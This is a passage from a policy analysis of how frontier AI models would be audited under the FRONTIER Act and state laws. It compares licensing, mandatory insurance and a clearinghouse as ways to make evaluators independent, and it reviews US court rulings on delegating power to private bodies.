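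The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Those covered 20 percent of visits, but the bill sets no minimum and does not require a different IVO to do the second assessment. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may persuade more firms to enter the market, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

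### Insurance, a clearinghouse and public licensing

The main proposals for making evaluators more independent change different parts of this arrangement.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What a lenient evaluator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing with public reports | The developer | The developer | Its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, if it hires outside experts | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's own money |
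| Clearinghouse | An independent body | All developers or the government, through a common fund | Its accreditation and future assignments |

The Institute for Law & AI favours mandatory liability insurance because an insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay for its mistake, whereas an auditor could keep its fee. For example, if a developer had $1 billion of cover and the insurer put the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, the insurer would charge about $1 million a year for cover that cost it an average of $10 million a year in claims.

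Insurance gives this incentive only up to the limit of the policy. American nuclear law partly addresses this by making reactor operators share the cost of a large accident beyond each operator's own insurance, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. AI developers could do the same, but insurance of any kind works only if victims can sue. The liability shield in the earlier SB 813 would have reduced the losses that give insurers a reason to be careful.

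Under a clearinghouse, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would accredit evaluators and assign them to developers. If six developers each paid $10 million a year, the clearinghouse could spend $60 million on assessments without any developer negotiating a fee. This would come closest to the Gujarat system. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a partial precedent. Listed companies and brokers fund it, and it inspects their auditors, but companies still choose which auditor to hire.

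A clearinghouse would need enough evaluators for assignment to protect their independence. With only two qualified firms, each developer would soon know both, and each firm would know that it was likely to be assigned to the same developer again. Independence would also depend on who ran the clearinghouse. The planned Standards Authority would be a poor choice if its founders controlled it. A public agency or a board without a developer majority would be more independent of the auditors' clients.

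Licensing with public reports requires the least change to existing bills. Publication would let outsiders notice an IVO that never found a serious problem. They would learn less if developers redacted most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's review. The FRONTIER Act exempts reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests, so researchers and journalists would depend mainly on what developers published.

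The FRONTIER Act could combine licensing with part of the clearinghouse model. Developers would still hire their regular IVOs, but the Commerce Department would randomly select another IVO to repeat some assessments, using fees on all very large developers to pay for the repeats. This would cost less than assigning every evaluator and would directly address the problem of detection. Insurance could be added later, once insurers had better evidence about the risks.

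An independent evaluator also needs tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, argues that the framework's outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own tests and the Commerce Department would judge whether they were adequate. The department would need its own experts, or it could repeat the European Commission's mistake of recognising biofuel schemes without checking how they worked.

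### Constitutional limits on private power

American courts allow private bodies to help the government but restrict their power to make binding decisions about other companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised system in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the federal regulator kept the final say.

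A dispute over horse racing shows why that final say matters. Congress let a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, write national safety rules for the sport. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the commission had too little power over those rules because it could reject them but not change them. Congress then gave the commission power to change them, and in 2024 the court accepted the rule-making but objected to the authority's enforcement powers. Another appeals court had upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration.

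The state AI laws give private auditors little binding power. Developers can ignore California's independent verification organizations and Connecticut's verifiers, and an Illinois auditor reports on a company but does not decide whether it may release a model. The liability shield in the earlier SB 813 might have been harder to defend as a delegation of state power, because a private body's standards would have affected whether an injured person could win compensation. Some state constitutions limit delegation more strictly than the federal one does. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight a crop pest.

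The FRONTIER Act mostly follows the pattern that federal courts have accepted. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, set minimum requirements for their assessments and decide whether to restrict a model, and a developer could challenge an emergency order in court. The act's weakest point may be the IVOs' freedom to update their tests under a procedure that the department approved in advance. A developer could argue that a private firm had changed the standard without government review.

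The risk would be much greater if an IVO's refusal automatically kept a model off the market. The rulings on FINRA and horse racing suggest that Congress would need to give an agency power to review the refusal, probably before it took effect. The agency would then need enough staff and access to form its own opinion of the model within days.
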